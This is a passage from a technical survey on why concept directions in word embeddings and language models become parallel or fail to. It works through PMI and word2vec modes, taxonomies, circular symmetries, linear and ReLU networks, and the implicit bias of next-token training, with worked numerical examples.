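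We can see why from the modes. If we sort the words by their attributes, the table of ratios is a *Kronecker product*. We can build it by taking the 2×2 table of factors for one attribute and replacing each entry with that entry times the whole table for the remaining attributes. Its modes follow from those of the 2×2 tables. Each 2×2 table has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2s. To get an eigenvector of the large table, we choose one of the two for every attribute and multiply their values, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues.

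Picking (1, 1) every time gives a constant mode with eigenvalue 2^d. It has the same value for all words, so it drops out of every difference. Picking (1, −1) for a single attribute gives an *attribute mode* with eigenvalue 2^d s, whose value for each word is that attribute. This mode changes by the same amount from female to male whatever else the words mean, so it keeps difference vectors parallel. Picking (1, −1) for two attributes gives a *product mode* with eigenvalue 2^d s₁s₂, whose value is the product of the two attributes. If the attributes are gender and royalty, its change from female to male has one sign for royal words and the opposite sign for non-royal words.

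### Four words worked through

Four words are enough for an analogy. Korchinski and colleagues work through this case in symbols. The numbers here are made up for illustration: royalty has strength 0.6 and gender 0.3. *King* and *queen* share royalty but not gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12. The full table is

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 2.08 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
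| **queen** | 1.12 | 2.08 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| **man** | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2.08 | 1.12 |
| **woman** | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.12 | 2.08 |

Converting each ratio to an entry of M* or to PMI changes the eigenvalues but leaves the four eigenvectors as they are.

| Mode | king | queen | man | woman | Eigenvalue, raw ratio | Eigenvalue, M* | Eigenvalue, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.94 | −1.08 |
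| Royalty | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.4 | 2.57 | 2.77 |
| Gender | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Product | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0 |

A three-dimensional embedding of the raw ratios contains the first three modes, so both gender steps are (0, 0, 1.10) and their cosine is 1. A fourth dimension adds the product mode, which changes the steps to (0, 0, 1.10, 0.85) and (0, 0, 1.10, −0.85). Their cosine drops to (1.2 − 0.72) / (1.2 + 0.72) = 0.25. The point king − man + woman is now 1.39 from *king* and 1.70 from *queen*, so a search for the nearest word returns *queen* only if it excludes *king*.

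With all modes present, the gender strength cancels out of this cosine, which depends only on the attribute in which the two pairs differ and equals (1 − 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.25. If the pairs differ in several attributes, the cosine is the product of one such factor for each attribute, so two attributes of strength 0.6 give a cosine of only 0.06. In this model, a full embedding of the raw ratios therefore has almost no gender direction shared across words of very different meaning.

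Extra dimensions can also harm analogies in larger vocabularies. Korchinski and colleagues simulated eight attributes of nearly equal strength, which group the modes into bands: 8 attribute modes, 28 products of two attributes, 56 products of three, and so on. Analogy accuracy with the raw ratios was perfect when the embedding ended at the edge of a band, at 9, 37 or 93 dimensions. When the strengths varied widely, as they do in real text, the bands overlapped and accuracy typically never became perfect, because a product of two strong attributes can outrank a weak attribute. For example, attributes of strength 0.6 and 0.5 have a product mode of relative strength 0.3, so it enters the embedding before the mode of an attribute with strength 0.2.

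### What the logarithm changes

The logarithm in PMI turns a product of factors into a sum. With a and b as the two words' values (+1 or −1) for one attribute, the logarithm of that attribute's factor is

½ log(1 − s²) + ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)] · ab

Adding these up over all attributes gives a constant and one term per attribute. No term contains two different attributes, so the PMI table has no product modes. It has at most d + 1 modes in total, and the analogies are exact whatever the strengths are. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the eigenvectors can mix the constant with the attributes, but each is still a weighted sum of attributes plus a constant. Each mode therefore changes by the same amount between the two words of every gender pair, so the difference vectors stay equal however many modes an embedding keeps. In the simulations with eight attributes, embeddings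 of the PMI table answered every analogy correctly when they had eight or more dimensions.

The simplified word2vec model learns M*, which lies between the two tables. Each entry of M* equals 2 tanh(PMI/2) (Nava and Wyart, 2026, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*). Because tanh levels off, it compresses large sums more than small ones. The attributes therefore no longer add up exactly, and a weak product mode returns. In the four-word example, its eigenvalue is 0.09, compared with 1.08 for gender. With all positive modes kept, the cosine between the gender steps is about 0.84 for M* and 1 for PMI. An analogy test would not reveal this difference, because with M* the point king − man + woman is still closer to *queen* (distance 0.62) than to *king* (1.08).

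M* departs further from exact parallels when the associations are stronger. Halving both strengths, to 0.3 and 0.15, raises the cosine for M* to 0.98, while the cosine for the raw ratio is still only 0.54. A theory based on M* therefore predicts nearly parallel differences for concepts that shift word use moderately, and less parallel ones for pairs separated by a very strong attribute.

### When the steps become parallel during training

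Under the growth law of modes, the eigenvalues for M* also give the order of learning in the example: royalty first, then gender, and the product mode much later. The constant mode has a negative eigenvalue, so a model with one vector per word never learns it. If training begins from an aligned start with a variance of 0.001 in each mode, the gender steps develop as follows:

| Time t | Gender variance | Product variance | Cosine of the gender steps |
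|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 1.02 | 0.002 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 1.08 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 48 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| End | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

At t = 2 the two steps already point in similar directions, although the gender mode has less than 1% of its final variance. The cosine can therefore rise while the steps are still far too short to solve an analogy. It peaks once the gender mode levels off, then slowly declines as the product mode grows. The product mode reaches half its height at about t = 48, compared with 6.5 for the gender mode. A run that stops after the gender mode levels off but before the product mode has grown ends with more nearly parallel steps than a run that continues to convergence.

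The same growth law applied to the raw ratios gives a much shorter window. The gender mode reaches half its height at t = 5.9 and the product mode at t = 9.1, so their growth overlaps, and the cosine peaks at about 0.81 before falling to 0.25. If the target were PMI, the product mode would have an eigenvalue of zero and would never grow, so the cosine would rise from 0 toward 1 and stay there.

### Noise, missing words and neutral words

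Real co-occurrence counts are noisy. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size, whereas the eigenvalue of an attribute mode grows in proportion to the vocabulary size. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and if each PMI value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 32. An attribute of strength 0.3 has an eigenvalue of 79, well above the noise, but one of strength 0.1 has an eigenvalue of 26 and is lost in the noise. In a larger vocabulary, the weaker attribute's eigenvalue would also exceed the noise.

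Korchinski and colleagues found excellent accuracy at roughly this noise level as long as the embedding had few dimensions. Accuracy collapsed when the number of dimensions reached the order of 2^(d/2)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error, because the many small noise modes together became comparable in size to an attribute mode. Those noise modes would be learned last during training.

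No language has a word for every combination of attributes. To test how much this matters, Korchinski and colleagues built a vocabulary from twelve attributes, deleted 85% of the words at random and added noise. Although less than 3% of the co-occurrence table remained, analogies worked very well in twelve or more dimensions. According to the theory, this is because the attribute modes persist as long as the remaining words far outnumber the attributes. A concept's eigenvalue is then roughly the number of words times a quantity set by the concept's strength, so the concept depends on the whole vocabulary and not only on the pairs in an analogy test. The model therefore predicts that analogies still work after all co-occurrences within the test pairs are removed.

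Many words have no gender. Giving each attribute a third, neutral value adds a mode that separates neutral words from gendered ones. Male and female words have the same value along this mode, so it does not change the step between them.

### Taxonomies

Many relations between words can't be described by independent yes-or-no attributes. For example, nouns form a hierarchy in which owls are birds, birds are animals and animals are organisms, and the attribute "can fly" makes little sense for a poppy. Nava and Wyart study such relations with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree of categories and subcategories. They assume that a pair's entry in M* is positive, depends only on the number of steps between the two words in this tree, and shrinks as that number grows. On Wikipedia, the average entry does shrink with distance, roughly exponentially.

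The theorems concern trees in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. Swapping the two branches under a word leaves all distances unchanged, so the modes fall into two kinds. Some depend only on a word's level in the tree. The others are *split modes*, each of which belongs to one branching point. At a given depth, a split mode is positive on one side of its branching point and negative on the other, and which side is positive can change with depth. It is zero outside the two branches because a word there is equally far from matching words on both sides, so their contributions cancel.

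Nava and Wyart then prove that the strongest split mode of a taller subtree is at least as strong as that of a shorter one. The table that determines the shorter subtree's split modes is a corner of the taller subtree's table, and extending a symmetric table this way cannot lower its largest eigenvalue. The strongest mode of all is a level mode with the same sign for every word. The same ordering of splits holds if every word has three or more children. It does not hold exactly for irregular trees, and Nava and Wyart treat the real WordNet as a perturbed version of the regular case.

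For a tree of organisms, the function 1.967 · e^(−1.235 × distance) fits the entries of M*. One can work out the modes of the seven-word version by hand. *Organism* is at the top, *plant* and *animal* are below it, and *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish* are at the bottom. The split between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of 2.71, while the splits between flowers and trees and between birds and fishes each have an eigenvalue of 1.80. With a starting variance of 0.001, the broad split reaches half its height at t = 2.9 under the growth law, and the two fine ones do so at t = 4.2.

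A taxonomy makes few differences parallel. The step from *fish* to *bird* and the step from *tree* to *flower* lie along different split modes and are exactly perpendicular. The steps from *flower* to *bird* and from *tree* to *fish* both cross from plants to animals, and they are parallel while the model has learned only the broad split. They become less parallel as the model learns the fine splits. In the seven-word example, their cosine eventually falls to 0.08, although a linear probe can still separate the animals from the plants without error. Whether this model counts as having a direction for "animal" therefore depends on whether we measure probe accuracy or mean cosine.

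To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled binary trees of 15 words each from 11,735 pairs of a word and a WordNet meaning, with up to 5,000 trees for every possible top word. They built word2vec-like embeddings from the 2,048 strongest positive modes of M* on Wikipedia, and also used the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google that was trained on three trillion tokens and also has 2,048 dimensions. For each tree and each k from 1 to 15, they measured how much the space spanned by the k strongest modes of the embedding overlaps with the space spanned by the k strongest modes of the theory. A score of 1 means full overlap, and random directions score k/15 on average. Summed over all k, a perfect match scores 7 points more than random directions.

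Both the word2vec-like embeddings and the Gemma unembeddings matched the theory substantially better than a baseline that assigned the vectors to words at random. The result held for trees under *organism* and *cognition*, and across the other top words. It supports the claim that the geometry extends beyond word2vec, but the baseline is lenient. Random words share no taxonomy, so any embedding that places related words near each other would have an advantage over it.

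Park and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a language model encodes *bird* as the direction for *animal* plus a perpendicular refinement because this lets the model change the kind of animal without changing whether the word denotes an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly perpendicular refinements both in Gemma and in embeddings computed from the fitted exponential formula alone, so word statistics are enough to produce the pattern. This doesn't rule out that a language model also benefits from it.

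### Circles, curves and other symmetries

Months, years and places vary along a scale. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that how often two such words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are on that scale. The entry in M* for January and February is then the same as the entry for June and July. This property is called *translation symmetry*, because shifting all the months by the same amount leaves M* unchanged.

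For a repeating scale such as the calendar, the modes of a table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. They come in pairs of equal strength, the first with one cycle per year, the second with two, and so on. Using a sine and cosine pair as coordinates places the months on a circle. If the table's entries decay exponentially with distance, the variance of the wave with n cycles is proportional to 1/(1 + (πnσ)²), where σ measures how slowly the entries decay. The one-cycle waves have the most variance, up to four times that of the two-cycle waves, so a word2vec-like model would learn the yearly circle before the waves with more cycles.

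On such a circle, "one month later" is a rotation, so no single concept direction can represent it. Each monthly step is turned 30 degrees from the previous one, which makes the step from January to February perpendicular to the step from April to May and opposite to the step from July to August. The average cosine between pairs of these twelve steps is −0.09.

An open-ended scale such as historical years gives a curve instead of a circle. Along the strongest mode, a year's position rises with the date across the middle of the range and reverses direction near the ends. While the model has learned only this mode, the steps between successive years in the middle are parallel. Each further mode bends the curve. A linear probe can still recover a year's position on the scale, with a mean squared error that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of modes the probe uses.

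Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings of 25,000 words computed from Wikipedia and with the hidden layers of Gemma 2 2B. The shapes agreed well in both. The theory also correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves. It typically got their absolute size wrong, because real tables have many negative eigenvalues that the simplest version of the theory ignores. The curve of the years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the symmetry partly fails.

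The circle of months doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month–month entries to the value for independence, and a 1,000-dimensional embedding still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words are also seasonal. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and the reverse holds for *beach*. Because so many words vary with the season, the seasonal modes have large eigenvalues, and changing a few entries hardly affects them. Adding ten highly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order. The circle also forms in a model that combines seasons with binary attributes, so a vocabulary can have circles for some relations and parallelograms for others.

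*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result from shifts to any *group* of transformations, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. It proves that if a group can turn any word of a family into any other without changing the co-occurrence table, the group largely determines the embedding. The embedding's coordinates come from the group's *irreducible representations*, the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the transformations, and the text determines only how strong each representation is.

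A test of the theorem used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The group's symmetries are transposing a chord and turning it upside down, which swaps major and minor. Replacing the entries that exact symmetry would make equal with their average still accounted for 82% of the variation in the table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. In the strongest plane, the chords formed the circle of fifths from music theory, with an average cosine of 0.98 between predicted and measured positions. The same circle appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91.

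In this plane, the step from major to minor turns with the chord's position on the circle, so the steps are not parallel. For example, the step from C major to C minor is opposite to the step from F-sharp major to F-sharp minor. A shared direction would need a representation that assigns one number to all major chords and its negative to all minor ones. The group has such a representation, but it was not strongly present in the statistics of Bach's music.

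Another test used 188 stars and constellations. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found the positions of these objects in the sky in the hidden layers of large language models. The theory predicts a sphere and then finer patterns called spherical harmonics. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the average cosine with the predicted sphere was 0.92, compared with 0.12 after shuffling the objects. Embeddings computed from four astronomy books scored 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. Storan and colleagues had selected those four from 24 books because their co-occurrences correlated with the true angles in the sky, so this result shows only that some astronomical text carries the pattern.

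The four-word example is a case of this theorem. Swapping male with female or royal with common leaves its table unchanged, and the representations of the group of these swaps are the constant, royalty, gender and product modes. The raw ratio, M* and PMI all have this symmetry, but the final cosines between their gender steps are 0.25, 0.84 and 1, respectively. Symmetry determines which modes are possible, but the differences are parallel only if the product modes are weak.

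### Where the assumptions fail

All these models give each word one meaning. If half the uses of *queen* had an unrelated sense with no bias toward royalty or gender, its royalty and gender coordinates in an embedding of the raw ratios would shrink by half. In those two coordinates, the cosine between king minus queen and man minus woman would fall from 1 to 0.90. Karkada and colleagues had this problem with *May*, whose other meaning shifts its position in the Wikipedia embeddings, so they excluded it when they computed the plane of the circle. Gemma 2 2B uses the surrounding words to distinguish the month from the verb, but no theory of this kind yet describes how. Nava and Wyart filtered out ambiguous words before their tests, so their good match does not show how such words behave.

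Attributes can also be correlated, for example if a vocabulary has more male than female royal words. In the binary model this mixes royalty and gender within the modes, which changes the order of learning, but the differences remain parallel when the target is PMI. The differences stop being parallel if two attributes interact, so that being female changes the neighbours of a royal word differently from those of a non-royal word. The PMI table then has a separate mode for the product of the two attributes. If the eigenvalue of this mode were 0.3 in the four-word example, the cosine would fall from 1 to 0.61. Korchinski and colleagues list ambiguous words and hierarchical attributes as limits of their model, and Storan and colleagues expect many word families to have no usable symmetry.

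The biggest gap on the question of timing is that these papers predict a finished spectrum. They compute the word embeddings directly from the modes of a table and compare them with language models that have already finished training. Inferring the order in which the modes are learned from their ranking requires knowing the training dynamics, which are known for the simplified word2vec model with small starting weights. If a language model's strongest direction separates plants from animals, its final weights don't show whether it learned that distinction first or last.

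## Theory: networks with hidden layers and next-token prediction

Word2vec compares stored word vectors directly. A language model computes its vectors in hidden layers and is trained to predict the next token. No theory yet solves the training of a model with both hidden layers and a next-token loss. Some theories include hidden layers but use a simple squared error, while others use the next-token loss but treat each context's vector as a free parameter. In both, the angle between difference vectors depends on how strongly the model learns product modes, which make the difference vector for one concept depend on another concept.

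### Linear networks and the order of categories

The simplest network with a hidden layer multiplies its input by one matrix to get a hidden vector, then multiplies that by a second matrix, the *readout*, to get its output. Such a network can only compute linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because its output depends on the product of the two matrices. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used such networks in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019) to study how categories emerge during learning.

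Their result concerns *singular directions*, which extend the idea of a mode to a table whose rows and columns stand for different things. Each direction pairs a pattern over the rows with a pattern over the columns, and its *singular value* σ gives its strength. As Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) summarize in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, if the inputs are orthogonal and the starting weights are small, each direction jumps from almost nothing to full strength after a wait proportional to 1/σ.

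A small example is a network that learns to list the properties of four items, *canary*, *salmon*, *rose* and *oak*. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the rose has petals and the oak has bark. The table of properties has a singular value of 2.65 for what all items share, 1.73 for animals against plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and rose against oak. In suitable units, the strength a of each direction follows da/dt = 2a(σ − a), where σ is its singular value. This is the same logistic growth as in the word2vec-like model. From a starting strength of 0.001, the directions reach half their final strength at t = 1.5, 2.2 and 3.5, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates the two animals.

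This order does not settle whether different pairs of items share the same animal–plant direction. The steps from *canary* to *rose* and from *salmon* to *oak* both go from an animal to a plant. In the hidden layer, the cosine between these steps peaks at about 0.85 at t = 2.1, then falls to 0.27 as the network learns what distinguishes individual items.

The theory requires orthogonal inputs, meaning that no item resembles another before training. But the hidden layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receive vectors that already overlap.

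### Measuring one concept in two contexts

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) allow overlapping inputs and track the cosine itself during training. Their task has two binary concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), which give four classes. They average the hidden vectors in each class, subtract the red-circle average from the red-square average and the blue-circle average from the blue-square average, and take the cosine between the two differences. Neuroscientists call a representation abstract if a concept keeps its direction across contexts, so Yang and colleagues call this cosine *abstraction*, α.

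Abstraction predicts how well a linear probe transfers. Suppose we fit a shape probe to red examples only and test it on blue ones. If the blue examples' scores are roughly normally distributed, the error rate is

error ≈ Φ(−α · ‖u‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, u is the blue difference vector and σ is the spread of blue examples of one shape along the probe's direction. If ‖u‖/2σ is 2, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. Such a transfer test is much better evidence of parallel structure than ordinary probe accuracy, which can be high even when α is low.

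Any vector that depends only on shape and colour has the form

m + s·a + c·b + sc·p

where s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The step from circle to square is then 2(a + p) for red and 2(a − p) for blue. The vector p is the product mode for shape and colour. If p is perpendicular to a, the cosine between the steps is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = ‖p‖² / ‖a‖²

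Yang and colleagues call ν an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, because p acts as noise when one looks for a shared shape direction. *Interaction ratio* is a more descriptive name. The inputs have an interaction ratio νx, the targets have νy, and training determines the ratio in the hidden layer.

### The exact trajectory

The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Its loss is the squared error plus a penalty, with strength 1/γ, on the size of the readout. Two assumptions make the equations solvable. The first is that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden vectors, as if it learned infinitely fast. The second is that the inputs, targets and starting hidden vectors share the same symmetry, which gives them the same orthogonal modes for shape, colour and their interaction.

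Each mode then evolves independently. Let v be γ times the mode's variance in the hidden layer, and let b be the mode's strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. Then

dv/dt = 2γb · v / (1 + v)²

and the solution is

½v² + 2v + ln v = 2γbt + constant

While v is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2γb, so the mode with the larger b grows faster. Once v is well above 1, the readout recovers most of the mode's part of the target, and growth slows, with v ≈ 2√(γbt). v never stops growing, because larger hidden vectors allow smaller readout weights. In the word2vec-like model, by contrast, each mode levels off at its eigenvalue.

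The two phases favour shape to different degrees. Early on, a mode's growth rate is proportional to b. In the long run, its size is proportional only to √b. The interaction ratio in the hidden layer therefore first drops very low and later recovers to √(νx νy), so the final cosine is

α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

One of the paper's simulations shows the effect with numbers. In the inputs, the shape component has length 1 and the interaction component 0.6, so νx = 0.36. The targets are shape, colour and 0.3 times their product, so νy = 0.09. The raw inputs have a cosine of 0.471 and the targets 0.835. The formula gives a final cosine of (1 − 0.18) / (1 + 0.18) = 0.695. With γ = 10 and starting weights of the average size in the simulation, and leaving out the noise in the inputs, the exact solution gives:

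| Time t | v for shape | v for interaction | Cosine α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.029 | 0.471 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.031 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.039 | 0.965 |
| 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.062 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.942 |
| 20 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 0.820 |
| 80 | 54.5 | 7.8 | 0.749 |
| End | – | – | 0.695 |

The shape direction is closest to parallel at t = 1.3, when the interaction has hardly grown and the shape mode has already begun to slow. The simulation's 800 updates correspond to t = 80, when the cosine is still 0.05 above its final value.

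Yang and colleagues prove that such a peak always occurs if νx νy is between 0 and 1 and the cosine starts below its final value. The size of the starting weights determines the height of the peak but not the end point. If the starting variances in the example are a hundred times smaller, the cosine peaks at 0.9997 and stays above 0.95 from t = 0.14 to t = 13.5, instead of from t = 0.32 to t = 4.4. If they are a hundred times larger, the cosine peaks at 0.716, at about t = 87.

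As the starting weights shrink toward zero, the peak cosine approaches 1 and the time spent near it grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the shrinkage. A network with very small starting weights can therefore look perfectly parallel for an entire practical training run, even if the equations predict that the cosine will eventually be much lower. The cosine can also rise long before the network performs well. With the smaller starting weights, it passes 0.95 when the network has removed only about 1% of the shape error.

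The assumption of an optimal readout matters most in this early phase. Yang and colleagues repeated the simulation with ordinary gradient descent, in which the readout starts at zero and learns at the same rate as the other layer. The loss and the cosine were close in the two versions late in training but differed early on, when the peak appeared in the version with the optimal readout. This simulation therefore does not establish that ordinary training produces the peak. Better evidence comes from a convolutional network, an image model, that they trained on pictures of coloured shapes without either assumption. Its cosine also rose and fell, then levelled off well below 1.

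### Data, targets and depth

The final cosine depends on νx and νy only through their product, so the differences become exactly parallel if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. Targets without an interaction are common in supervised learning. For example, a network with one output for shape and another for colour has νy = 0, so its final cosine is 1 however entangled its inputs are. Wang, Johnston and Fusi had already proved that the last layer of such a network is perfectly abstract when the loss is at its minimum.

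The result changes if the same network is trained to predict the class, with one output each for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. Shape, colour and their interaction are then equally strong in the targets, so νy = 1. With νx = 0.36 as before, the final cosine is 0.25, lower than in the raw inputs. A next-token predictor resembles this network because it has to predict the exact token. Yang and colleagues note that νy can be sizeable for next-token prediction because each target is a random draw from several possible continuations. They add that inputs with little interaction can compensate for this.

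Depth makes the targets count for more. For a linear network with L hidden layers, the final interaction ratio in the last hidden layer is

ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1))

In the example with νx = 0.36 and νy = 0.09, the final cosine is 0.69 with one hidden layer, 0.77 with three and 0.80 with six. It approaches the targets' cosine of 0.83 as layers are added. In the six-layer network, the cosine rises from layer to layer and is 0.67 in the third. But adding layers raises the final cosine only if the targets are more parallel than the inputs. With the class-naming targets, going from one hidden layer to six would lower it from 0.25 to 0.07. The derivation assumes that all layers contribute equally to the growth of each mode, which may not hold in ordinary training.

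To test whether the predictions hold outside the solvable model, Yang and colleagues trained small nonlinear image models (residual networks) on the pictures of coloured shapes. Each class had 1,000 images, and the size, orientation and background of the objects varied at random. Averaged over 20 random starts, the highest cosine fell as the starting weights grew, the final cosine rose with depth, and directions were more parallel in deeper layers than in shallow ones. All three trends support the direction of the effects the theory predicts, but not their exact sizes, and the task is far simpler than language.

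### What erf and ReLU do

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden value. Yang and colleagues study two such functions. The error function, *erf*, is an S-shaped curve that levels off on both sides. *ReLU* leaves positive values alone and sets negative ones to zero. Their results hold for networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width.

At any given moment, neither erf nor ReLU can strengthen a parallel structure that is already present. Each multiplies the cosine by a factor between 0 and 1, which can be much smaller for ReLU. Suppose the four class vectors before the nonlinearity consist of a shape part and a colour part of equal length, with no interaction, so the cosine is 1. It stays at 1 after erf but drops to 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, after ReLU. A ReLU unit that receives a mixture of shape and colour may be active for red squares and inactive for the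 other three classes, which creates an interaction that the unit's inputs did not have.

The activation function also affects the final cosine. For erf with a gentle slope and a weak penalty on the readout, the final cosine before the nonlinearity approaches that of the linear network. For ReLU, the final cosine depends much more on interaction in the inputs and much less on interaction in the targets. When the targets have no interaction, a linear network always ends with a cosine of 1, but a ReLU network, under some further symmetry assumptions, does so only if νx is at most 1. At νx = 2.7, the ReLU network's final cosine is 0.2. As νx grows further, the cosine approaches −1, so the shape step for blue examples points opposite to the one for red examples.

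This helps explain why, in earlier experiments by Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, networks with tanh, another S-shaped function, often had more parallel structure than ReLU networks. Yang and colleagues conjecture that ReLU-like functions suit next-token prediction because nobody can design its targets to be free of interaction, but they do not test this.

They do test the weakening effect in a language model, Google's Gemma 4 E2B. For 18 bilingual concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each, they measured the vectors after the last layer. They then replaced the GELU function, a smooth relative of ReLU, with the identity in the block just before the measurement. The difference vectors became more parallel for all 18 concepts. Probes generalized as well or better for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The same change improved or preserved the cosine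 for shape in every layer of DINOv3, a vision transformer. These results go beyond the theorem, which does not cover GELU. However, both models had finished training, so the tests provide no evidence about the predicted path or the peak. The theory also leaves out *attention*, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text.

### Linear concepts from the next-token loss

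A language model ends by comparing a vector f for the context with the unembedding g of every token. The *softmax* function turns the inner products into probabilities:

P(token | context) = exp(f · g) / (sum of exp(f · g′) over all tokens g′)

If we divide one token's probability by another's and take the logarithm, the sum cancels and leaves f · (g₁ − g₂). The difference between the two tokens' unembeddings therefore determines how a context shifts the odds between them.

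*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) combines this fact with a model of text. In this model, each token has a value for every binary concept, and a context fixes some of those values. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so *king* and *queen* can both follow. Only the fixed concepts influence which token comes next.

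Their first result extends the ratio argument for word embeddings to contexts. If the odds of female to male are the same in every context that leaves gender open, as they are when all concepts are independent, then queen minus king and woman minus man have the same projection onto the space spanned by the vectors of those contexts. The result doesn't cover the rest of the space. It is also trivial if the two genders are equally likely, because the log-odds are then zero and so are both projections.

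The second result fills this gap using contexts that do fix gender. After a context that requires a female word, *king* should have a probability of zero, which softmax can approach only if the inner products grow without limit. Training therefore never reaches a minimum, and the direction in which the vectors grow is what matters. Many directions would drive the loss to zero, but gradient descent always leads to a particular one. Such a preference is called an *implicit bias*. It comes from the training objective and the algorithm rather than from an added penalty (*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, 2024).

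Jiang and colleagues isolate a small part of the training problem that has only two contexts, one that fixes the concept to female and one that fixes it to male. Let their vectors be f₁ and f₀, and let Δ be a female token's unembedding minus that of its male counterpart. Each word pair contributes

exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

to the loss. With the context vectors held fixed, this is a classification problem, for which gradient descent is known to turn Δ toward the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. Every word pair faces the same two contexts, so all difference vectors turn toward the same direction.

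An invented example in two dimensions shows how this happens. Let f₁ be (1, 0) and f₀ be (0, −1), so the widest-margin direction is the diagonal. Suppose queen minus king starts at (3, 0) and woman minus man at (0, 3). Under gradient flow, a coordinate that starts at x equals ln(eˣ + t) at time t. In each difference, the smaller coordinate grows faster because the loss depends on it more strongly. The cosine between the two differences therefore rises from 0 at the start to 0.43 at t = 1, 0.94 at t = 10 and 0.999 at t = 100.

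Jiang and colleagues prove that the token differences also line up with f₁ − f₀ when the context vectors are trained too, provided that all vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. Random vectors in many dimensions nearly satisfy this condition, and in their simulations the alignment formed even when the condition was not met. In this small problem the cosine tends to 1, unlike in Yang and colleagues' general case. The two results are compatible because the targets have no interaction when the contexts fix only one concept.

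The evidence for the full training problem comes from a simulation by Jiang and colleagues. They generated random networks of dependencies among three to seven concepts, drew examples from them, hid some of the concepts and trained the model to predict the complete list. The model had a separate trainable vector for every token and every context. The average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was between 0.972 and 0.997 for tokens, and it rose rapidly as the loss fell. However, the directions depend on which contexts appear in training. If the model learns only from contexts that fix the first concept or the first two, the difference vector for the second concept points in a different direction depending on whether the first is on or off. More varied contexts make the directions independent of each other.

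Several assumptions fail in a real language model. No language has a token for every combination of concepts, and real models have far fewer dimensions than concepts. A transformer computes its context vectors from shared weights, so changing one vector changes others. The difference vectors stayed reasonably parallel in further simulations, where Jiang and colleagues left out some tokens and contexts, reduced the number of dimensions and replaced gradient descent with Adam, a common variant. They did not test what happens when a transformer computes the context vectors during training.

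They examined a trained transformer, Meta's LLaMA-2. Unembedding differences for the same concept were partly aligned, and those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. To compare contexts with tokens, they averaged the vector differences between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences. This average was closer to token directions for related language concepts than to most others. The cosines were much lower than in the simulations. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't show that implicit bias produced it, because the theories based on word statistics also predict partly shared directions.

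### Which words can follow which contexts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis start from the training text instead of a list of concepts. They use an abstraction called the *unconstrained features model*, which gives every distinct context its own freely trainable vector. Training adjusts a table of word vectors and a table of context vectors, whose product gives the score of each word after each context. The loss is the usual next-token loss plus a very small penalty on the size of the vectors.

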